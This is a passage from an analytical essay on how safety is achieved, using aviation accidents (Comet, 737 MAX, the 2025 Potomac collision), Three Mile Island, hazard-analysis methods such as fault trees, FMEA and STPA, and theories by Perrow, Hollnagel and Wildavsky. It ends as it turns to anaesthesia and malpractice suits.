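The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets, and engineers made about 60 changes to guard against the causes they could think of, including fire and a burst engine. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

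The Comet crashes are about as direct a test of the strong claim as we are likely to find. The government, the airline and the manufacturer all badly wanted the Comet to be safe, and they spent ten weeks improving it without knowing what was wrong with it. The second aircraft crashed sixteen days after flights resumed.

Investigators at Farnborough suspected metal fatigue, the gradual growth of cracks under repeated loads. An airliner's cabin swells slightly each time the crew pressurises it and shrinks on the way down. They put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in the cabin while jacks bent the wings. They used water for safety, as the boiler inspectors had. The aircraft had already made 1,221 flights, and after the equivalent of another 1,836, the cabin tore open from the corner of a hatch. The two lost aircraft had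 made fewer flights, 1,290 and about 900, but the number of flights before a fatigue failure varies a good deal. Wreckage from the sea off Elba also showed a fatigue crack at an opening in the roof.

De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue and tested for it. Their test section survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, but they had earlier pumped the same section up to about twice its working pressure to check its strength. This stretched the metal at the corners, and when the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed it, which delayed cracking. The ordinary-engineering claim was therefore half right about the Comet, because its engineers anticipated the failure mode unprompted but their test overstated how long the section would last.

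### Flying into the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside, or into the ground short of a runway, because they don't know how low they are. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. It was a leading cause of airline deaths when Don Bateman, a Canadian engineer, developed the ground proximity warning system in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The device bounces radio waves off the ground to measure the aircraft's height, calculates how fast that height is decreasing, and sounds a warning to pull up.

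Some airlines had begun fitting ground proximity warning systems by December 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Within weeks, the FAA ordered airlines to fit the systems to all large jets by the end of 1975.

Between September 1971 and December 1974, US airlines lost at least five passenger jets in this way, killing more than 450 people. In the twenty years from December 1975, they lost about four. Traffic was growing, so the rate per flight fell to perhaps a tenth of its earlier level. Better radar and approach aids probably account for some of the drop.

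The device had its own flaw: it measured only the ground directly below, so it gave crews very little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. Bateman's team was already working on a version that compared the aircraft's position with a map of the world's terrain, compiled partly from Soviet maps. The FAA made this version compulsory in stages up to 2005. US airlines do not appear to have lost a passenger jet to this kind of accident since Cali, although crews elsewhere have ignored the alarm and crashed.

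### Near misses

Six weeks before the TWA crash in Virginia, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had an anonymous reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. A pilot or controller who makes a mistake sends a report to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. Analysts there remove the names, look for hazards and issue alerts. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive any penalty. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A pilot who expects a fine has a good reason to keep quiet, so by reducing the legal pressure on individual pilots, the waiver lets the industry learn about failure modes it would otherwise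 miss.

In the late 1990s, after several bad crashes, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. To decide which hazards to fix first, the team grouped past accidents by type, ranked the types by how much they contributed to the risk of death, and estimated how much of that risk each proposed remedy would remove. In a hypothetical case where flights into terrain cause 30 percent of deaths and a device would prevent 90 percent of those crashes, fitting it to 80 percent of the fleet would prevent about 22 percent of all deaths, while even a perfect remedy for a problem that causes 2 percent of deaths would prevent only that 2 percent.

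The team set out to cut the risk of dying on a US airline by 80 percent in ten years. By its own calculation, the risk had fallen by 83 percent by 2008. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft during those years, which may explain part of the drop. But the team chose its priorities from accident records, whereas public anger tends to follow the latest crash.

### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines are a good test of whether customers leave unsafe companies, because the public knows whose aircraft has crashed. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied American airline accidents from 1960 to 1985 and found that a serious one cost shareholders about 1 percent of the company's value on average. This loss was statistically significant but much smaller than the harm to the victims. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. After deregulation,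 there was weak evidence that they avoided the airline involved.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989) compared crashes in which the airline was at fault with crashes in which it was not. The airline's shares fell by about 2 percent when it was at fault and showed no clear fall otherwise. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to the airline's damaged reputation. Investors were therefore punishing airlines for carelessness, as Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation predicts, but they could do so only after somebody had formed an idea of the cause.

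A loss of 1 or 2 percent is small, and an airline that cuts corners without having a crash avoids even that. These studies measure only the response to crashes, so they leave out managers' fear of a much larger loss, which may influence them even if such losses are rare. Even so, it is hard to credit passengers and investors with much of the improvement since 1960 when they responded so weakly to actual crashes.

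### Downer's paradox

Regulators expect some critical parts of an airliner to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, notes that demonstrating this with one test rig would take more than 114,000 years of running without a failure. He argues that no test or calculation can justify such confidence, and yet airliners are that reliable.

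Engineers use duplicate parts to get round the limits of testing. If one pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, two independent pumps have a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together. A laboratory can check the first number, but the second holds only if the pumps are independent, and the DC-10's hydraulic systems were not. Tests also have to resemble real use in every way that matters, and engineers cannot be sure they know all of those ways. De Havilland's test of the Comet reproduced the pressure of each flight, but the metal in the test no longer behaved like the metal of the aircraft in service.

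Downer's explanation is that the industry learned from experience. Engineers calculated what they could, then studied failures to find what the calculations had missed. They also changed their designs slowly, sometimes giving up attractive new materials, so that lessons from one model still applied to the next. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how manufacturers designing a new airliner study the delays, cancellations, heavy maintenance and accidents of earlier models. Downer develops the argument in *Rational Accidents* (2023).

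Concorde fits this account, because it made fewer than 100,000 flights in 27 years and so gave engineers little experience to learn from. In 1979, burst tyres punctured a Concorde's fuel tanks at Washington. In 2000, a burst tyre led to a fire and a crash near Paris that killed 113 people. That single crash gave Concorde a rate of more than 10 fatal accidents per million flights.

Boeing also reduced the danger from the 787's batteries without fully knowing why they had failed. It had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two did so within the first 100,000, in January 2013. Investigators found that a short circuit had overheated a cell, but they couldn't fully explain the short circuit. Boeing separated the cells better and enclosed each battery in a steel box vented to the outside, so that a fire would do little harm whatever started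 it.

However, most of the 787's fuselage is made of carbon fibre, a much bigger change than a battery, and the type flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash. So a major design change doesn't always produce a worse aircraft. Downer also says that tests and oversight are vital, and that they are insufficient only at the highest levels of reliability.

His argument is the strongest evidence from aviation for the trial-and-error claim. It also shows that trial and error requires a large fleet, many years of service, designs that change slowly, and investigators who can recover the wreckage.

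### The 737 MAX

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make the 737 MAX safe, since it had orders for thousands of them. It also had a reason to make the aircraft seem as much like the older 737 as possible, because airlines did not want to pay for simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

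Boeing considered this hazard before the MAX entered service but misjudged it. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, including a false stall warning. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

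On 28 October 2018 the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, but their written report left out much of what had happened. The next morning the same aircraft crashed with another crew, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It sent pilots a reminder and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

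Boeing's shares fell by about 7 percent on the day of the first 737 MAX crash, but they reached a record high nine days before the second. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The revised software compares two sensors and cannot keep pushing the nose down.

This case counts against the strong claim, because powerful commercial pressure didn't correct the design. It also counts against hazard analysis, because Boeing's engineers wrote down the right failure mode but gave it the wrong rating, much as AECL's engineers had done with the Therac-25. Downer wrote *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* after a panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024. He says that the two crashes came from avoidable design faults. He also observes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications,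 but can never define a light modification exactly. If a stable design is good evidence of safety, a manufacturer has an incentive to describe a new design as an old one.

### The collision over Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. A helicopter route followed the river beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter flying along the east bank at the 200-foot limit would pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The Army helicopter was at about 278 feet. Its crew had told the controller they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, but they were probably looking at something else or had answered out of habit.

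People had been reporting near misses there for years. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) states that between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded 348 occasions when a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between early 2020 and October 2024. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision.

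The airport's controllers had identified the problem. After a near collision in almost the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They later asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the pilots' charts. The FAA refused, partly because it said "hotspots" belonged on charts of airport surfaces. It was also required to review helicopter routes every year, but investigators found no evidence that it had done so in Washington.

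The strongest day-to-day pressure on the controllers was to land more aircraft. In 2023 the regional control centre asked for a lower arrival rate, but its manager told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political". The following year Congress authorised five more daily round trips. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the arrival rate and airline schedules among the factors that contributed to the crash. It gives the FAA's placement of the route and failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said people should be angry that no one had listened for years, KTVZ reports.

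Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts. The controllers had been right about the danger, but they had no power to close the route, and customers of a government agency can't switch to a competitor.

Some of the organisations involved did lack information. The Army didn't collect the flight data that would have shown its helicopters flying too high, and helicopter operators mostly didn't know when they had set off a jet's collision alarm. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. But the FAA had the data and the controllers' explanation of it. This is a problem for the trial-and-error claim, because near misses are the least harmful errors to learn from and the FAA had data on hundreds of them.

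### The accident rate now

The collision and the crash of an Air India 787 in June accounted for more than 77 percent of the deaths on board aircraft in 2025, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026), which reports figures from the airlines' trade association. There were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. The five-year rate of fatal accidents is a better guide than yearly deaths, because a single large crash can change a year's total a good deal. That rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

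Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown (Downer, 2017). At that rate, the flights of 2025 would have had more than 38,000 fatal crashes, assuming they averaged 1,000 miles each.

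## Nuclear power and the limits of foreseeing failures

Airlines and aircraft makers learned much of what they know about safety from crashes. Reactor designers expected few accidents and could not accept many, so they tried to work out in advance how a reactor might fail. Russell's engineer in the Future of Life Institute conversation, who asks what happens when sodium meets water, takes the same approach. By the mid-1970s the nuclear industry had probably analysed its possible failures more formally than any other civilian industry, so it is a good test of what such analysis can do.

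### Fault trees and event trees

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. American power plants had not had one, so he could not base the estimate on past accidents. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate it from the chances of individual components failing, using "fault tree" methods and the growing record of plant performance.

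A fault tree, like the one AECL drew for the Therac-25, puts the accident at the top and the faults that could cause it below. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps. Either can supply enough water, and each fails once in 100 demands. The core goes without water only if both fail, so an engineer joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies them:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

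Now suppose that both pumps draw on one power supply, which fails once in 1,000 demands. The core goes without water if the supply fails, or if the supply works and both pumps fail anyway. The engineer puts an OR gate above the pumps and adds:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 910

Sharing the supply makes a loss of water eleven times more likely. Adding a third pump would only lower the chance to about 1 in 1,000, while giving each of the two pumps its own supply would lower it to about 1 in 8,300. A designer can therefore use the tree to see what to change, even if its figures are rough. Engineers call a fault like this a common-cause failure. Another example is the burst disc that cut all three hydraulic systems at Sioux City.

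An event tree starts with an initial failure and traces what could happen next. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 100 years. If the pumps then fail with a probability of 0.0011, the core overheats about once in 91,000 years. If the containment building also fails in one in ten of these cases, radioactive material escapes about once in 910,000 years. But the result depends on which branches the engineer has drawn. If the operators switch off working pumps after one leak in 20, the core overheats about once in 2,000 years, and an engineer who left out that branch would underestimate how often the core overheats by a factor of more than 40.

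The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, combined thousands of these paths. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC, which had taken over regulation that January, describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both the chance of an accident and its consequences. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that meant an average of one meltdown every 200 years, and most meltdowns would probably kill nobody. An accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did the same.

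Rasmussen's team included operator errors but admitted that it had "no way of proving" it had considered every possible accident sequence. It also declined to say how often a thousand reactors would melt down in the year 2000. Even the most ambitious hazard analysis of its time relied partly on trial and error, since the team expected later designs to become safer with experience, as cars and aircraft had.

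In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, kept the reactor water under pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

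At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. A crew had been clearing a blockage in a feedwater purifier, and water that leaked into the air lines operating its valves probably caused the failure. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the fuel still produced about 6 percent as much heat as the core had before shutdown, so the core still needed cooling.

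Three emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked both of their pipes. Perhaps somebody had forgotten to reopen the valves after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed, and the operators didn't discover the problem for eight minutes.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The plant had installed the light after a similar failure a year earlier.

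High-pressure pumps then began pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, because a circuit with no steam in it has no cushion against sudden changes in pressure. But the reactor was losing water, and the level was rising because water was moving up towards the open valve while steam formed elsewhere in the circuit. No gauge showed how much water covered the core.

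More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," said Craig Faust, one of the operators. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

At 6.22 somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. The reactor had lost over a third of its cooling water in the first 100 minutes, and the upper part of the core had boiled dry. The metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which burned that afternoon and raised the pressure in the containment building by 28 psi, but the building withstood it. When engineers got a camera into the reactor years later, they found about half of the core had melted.

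In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the radiation would cause fewer than ten cancer deaths, and quite possibly none, among the two million people living within 50 miles. It put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion if the plant could run again, which it never did. The accident would have been minor if the operators had left the high-pressure pumps on.

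### Large pipes and small leaks

Regulators and manufacturers had decided that the worst equipment failure would be the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe. They studied this accident diligently and designed plants to survive it. The President's Commission found that they had become preoccupied with it and assumed that a plant able to withstand a large break could withstand anything smaller.

A large break empties the circuit so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, but a small leak may go on for hours, which gives operators time to decide what is happening and act. The operators that morning had scored above the national average in their licensing examinations, but their training simulator could not reproduce what they faced, a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure.

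The Reactor Safety Study had identified this danger in 1975. According to the President's Commission, the study showed that leaks of about this size were much more likely than large breaks and could lead to the same result. The commission added that, by the study's figures, American plants had run long enough that an accident like this one should have been expected. That seems inconsistent with the study's estimate of one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years, which implies only a 2 percent chance of a melt in the roughly 400 reactor-years completed by 1979. The commission was presumably referring to the leak, and the study would have predicted that automatic cooling would keep most leaks from causing serious damage. In any case, the NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed designs.

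The rules also required strict checks only for equipment classed as "safety-related". The relief valve was not, so the plant's quality programme did not cover it. Carmakers later made a similar mistake when they strengthened only the side of the car that the IIHS was scoring.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. But the reactor was at only 9 percent of full power, and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the plant escaped serious damage.

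At least three people understood what this meant. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators might repeat the error. A month later a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that, had the same event happened at full power, it was "perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, independently worked out that the pressurizer level could be misleading. He sent his analysis that April to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to answer. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

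The President's Commission also found that the relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and that the company had not told its customers. Even a good warning might not have reached the people who needed it. The technical analysts at Three Mile Island who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear training, the reports could take months to reach the right person, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

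This case gives some support to the ordinary-engineering claim, because engineers found the failure mode without prompting from outsiders. But they found it only after the valve had failed, and their employers did not act on it. The strong claim gets less support. The plant's owners stood to lose more than $1 billion, and opponents of nuclear power were watching the whole industry closely. With that much at stake, the owners would surely have wanted to read the memorandum, but it never reached them.

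### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

An accident at one reactor had damaged the reputation of every other, and a second might have ended the industry, so American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. When customers and voters cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, each company has a good reason to police the rest.

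INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each station roughly every two years and grade it. The institute reveals the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant sits among rivals who know its grade. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the grades in setting premiums. INPO combines this pressure with information. Its staff sift event reports from all the plants, send out the important ones with recommendations, and check on later visits that each plant has acted on them, which nobody had been responsible for doing after Davis-Besse.

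At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, the industry put strong pressure on one of its own members. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In early 1988 it took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave the industry's figures to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. In the early 1980s, he said, a typical American reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced more than 91 percent and usually went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

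These are large improvements, but INPO was not responsible for all of them. The NRC also demanded better training, control rooms and procedures after 1979, and plants tend to have fewer faults once they are no longer new. Every American utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Commercial pressure may have helped too, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. In a 2014 paper, the economist Catherine Hausman compared plants that deregulation had exposed to market prices with plants that still had regulated prices. She found no sign that safety had suffered, and some measures had improved.

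This counts in favour of market pressure, at least for failures that interrupt production. But the same pressure can discourage owners from looking for faults when finding one means shutting the plant. In 2001 the NRC asked plants with a particular kind of reactor lid to check it for cracks by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner negotiated a delay until February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin lining to hold in the reactor's water. Engineers had known for years that boric acid corrodes this steel, and INPO had been sharing reports for more than two decades.

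### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island accident for the President's Commission, doubted that any list of possible failures could be complete. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have two properties that make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. Their parts interact in unexpected ways, which he called interactive complexity, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening.

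Perrow's argument is persuasive largely because failures can combine in so many ways. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible sets of three. The faults that combined at Three Mile Island were all minor: a leaking water purifier, two closed valves, a stuck valve and a misleading light. Perrow also argued that safety devices add new interactions. The light is an example, because the plant had fitted it to help operators notice a stuck valve. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

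Three Mile Island supports Perrow less well than it first appears to. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, pointed out in 2001 that people had seen the important part of the sequence before and had written warnings about it. The combination of the stuck valve, the rising level and the mistaken operators had occurred at Davis-Besse. Perrow might answer that the next accident will be a different combination, and he may be right. But engineers do not have to list 166 million combinations, because most would do no harm and many of the rest end in the same few states, such as a core without enough water. An operator with a gauge for the water in the core would not have needed to know which valve had stuck.

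### Two hospital teams and one process

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is meant to produce the kind of list Perrow distrusted. Aerospace and car engineers have used it for decades, and hospitals adopted it in the 1990s. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could go wrong, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

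In 2009 Nada Shebl and two colleagues published a simple test of the method. They asked two teams from hospitals in the same English trust to analyse how staff gave patients two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) sets out the results side by side.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures identified | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
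| Causes identified | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams did not agree on the five most important failures either.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same method gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Seventeen of the second team's 50 failures were already on the first team's list, which suggests that the first team had found about a third of all the failures. The total would then be about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147, of which the two teams found 83 and missed about 64. The true total is higher if some failures are easier to spot than others, and lower if the teams described the same failure in different words.

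Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams had foreseen 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident reported. The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. But hospital staff report only some of their mistakes, so the teams may have been less wrong than this suggests.

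A separate problem is that the scores from 1 to 10 only rank failures. A severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues show that two failures can both score 192, one with a severity of 3 and the other with a severity of 8. Raising each severity by one point takes the first failure to 256 but the second only to 216, so the milder one now looks more urgent.

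Other hospital studies report similar problems with the scores. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different ways of combining team members' scores produced different rankings of the failures. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that at a British radiotherapy centre, individual scores differed by more than 5 points for half of the 34 failures on the first list. The staff then improved the list by discussing it, removing two failures and adding four.

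The method also takes a lot of staff time. In *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) estimate that a typical analysis takes 96 hours of staff time, and ask whether there is enough evidence to justify the method's wide use. In the hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics in six months but completed only 8, mostly because they lacked time.

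This undermines the use of a finished FMEA as proof of safety, but it does much less to undermine the case for looking for failures in advance. Only 14 of the 70 people Shebl invited took part, and an aerospace company would put more effort into the analysis. Even so, each team found dozens of ways a patient could be harmed before anyone was. A hospital that combined both teams' findings with its own incident reports would have a much better list than either team produced.

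### Hollnagel and ordinary work

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, thinks that people who study failures look at too little of the evidence. If an operation goes wrong once in 10,000 times, it goes right the other 9,999. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) he argued that success and failure both come from the way people constantly adjust their work to circumstances that the procedures don't quite fit. He wanted safety staff to study those adjustments as well as accidents.

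Davis-Besse suggests why this could be useful. Its operators made the same mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island but recovered in 20 minutes instead of more than two hours. An investigator who asked how they realised the valve was open might have learned something useful to other crews.

But ordinary work can also hide a danger. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. For weeks, the pipe below the relief valve had been hotter than the procedures allowed, and the operators should have closed the backup valve. They had adjusted to the heat and kept the plant running, so on the morning of the accident they did not take a hot pipe as a sign of a leak. Someone studying what went right in February 1979 might have admired their flexibility. To tell a useful adjustment from a dangerous one, an investigator needs some idea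 of how the reactor could fail. Hollnagel presented his approach as an addition to the study of failures, and it is more convincing in that role than as a replacement.

### Unsafe actions by working parts

Leveson shares some of these doubts about lists of broken parts, but she responds with a different kind of hazard analysis. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designer intended. Analysts first decide what losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, what commands each controller can give and what information it gets back. For each command, they ask four questions, which the table applies to the emergency water at Three Mile Island.

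| How could the command be unsafe? | Emergency water |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The pumps stay off during a leak |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The pumps keep filling a circuit that is already full |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pumps start after the core has overheated |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operators cut the flow while water is still escaping |

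Finally, the analysts ask why a sensible person or a working machine would do each of these things. An operator might cut the flow because he thinks the circuit is full. He might think so because the only level he can see is the pressurizer's, and because the relief valve's light shows the command sent to the valve instead of its position. None of this requires a pump to break, so an analyst who asked only how each part could break would probably miss it. The same questions would have suited the Therac-25, whose software sent the beam while the turntable was in the wrong place.

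Analysts can easily find the cause of an accident they already know about. In a better test, the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for utilities, had analysts apply several methods to the design of a real nuclear plant system without telling them about an incident that had occurred there. Leveson reports that only the analysts using STPA found the sequence of events behind it. She invented the method, so someone else needs to confirm this, and a single incident is a small sample. STPA's results also depend on who draws the diagram, and few researchers have checked whether two teams using it would agree any better than Shebl's teams did.

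### Wildavsky and errors that people can survive

Aaron Wildavsky made the most thorough case against anticipating failures in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought that the same things usually bring both danger and benefit. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the day. A regulator who bans anything that might do harm therefore also gives up the safety it would have brought and what people would have learned by trying it. Wildavsky argued that most imagined dangers never arrive, and that money spent guarding against them can't be spent on the ones that do. He preferred resilience, the ability to cope with trouble after it appears, and thought the best way to acquire it was to try things and correct the mistakes.

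Three Mile Island offers some good evidence for his view. Engineers had spent years preparing for a different kind of accident, and the President's Commission concluded that rules as voluminous as the NRC's could reduce safety because companies came to equate obeying them with being safe. Yet the containment building, which engineers had designed for large pipe breaks, withstood a hydrogen fire that they had not expected so early in an accident. Preparing for one accident had made the plant better able to survive another, so anticipation does not always reduce resilience.

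Wildavsky limited his argument for trial and error to errors small enough for people to survive and correct. Nuclear power is a hard case for this argument because serious accidents are both rare and large. If the Reactor Safety Study was right, the owners of 100 reactors would wait about 200 years before they had a core melt to learn from. At least five commercial reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is several times the study's rate, but the study covered only American designs, and one severe accident in about 5,000 American reactor-years is compatible with its estimate.

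The industry can learn faster from near misses, as airlines do, and fault trees help it decide which ones matter. In the example of the two pumps, suppose an inspector finds that one has been broken for a month. The chance of losing all water during that month was about 1 in 91, ten times higher than anybody thought. The NRC has calculated figures like this for real events since shortly after Three Mile Island, under a programme that looks for accident precursors. Such a programme needs the experience that Wildavsky valued, but it also needs fault trees, which he might have thought a poor use of money, to work out how much a fault like the broken pump raised the risk of an accident.

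Fukushima shows what happens when the first full-scale trial is too large. In 2008 engineers at its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which had defences for a wave of less than 6 metres. Managers asked for further study. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its backup generators started. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded generators and electrical switchgear, and five of the six reactors lost their backup power too. The flood disabled several backups at once, as a failure of the shared supply does in the two-pump example. Three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

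Anyone who relies on trial and error therefore has to know beforehand roughly how bad the worst error could be. Past trials cannot show this if the worst error has not happened yet, so someone has to estimate it from the design, as Rasmussen's team tried to do. Because of the limit Wildavsky sets, his own method requires this hazard analysis first.

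## Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists could learn by trial and error more easily than reactor owners, because each accident harmed one patient and hospitals gave millions of anaesthetics a year. Even so, after more than a century of practice, anaesthesia was still killing people who had come in for minor operations. *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (Hyman and Silver, 2005) cites death rates of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the 1970s and 1980s. About half of these deaths were preventable. By the usual account, American death rates then fell at least tenfold in roughly a decade. The fall followed a wave of malpractice suits, and Hyman and Silver, both law professors, think the suits caused it.

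### Lawsuits and television

In the mid-1970s commercial insurers began to leave the malpractice market, and American doctors struggled to find cover. Premiums then rose to several times their old level. In many areas anaesthetists paid two or three times as much as the average doctor. According to Medical Economics, their average premium in 1985 was $18,112.

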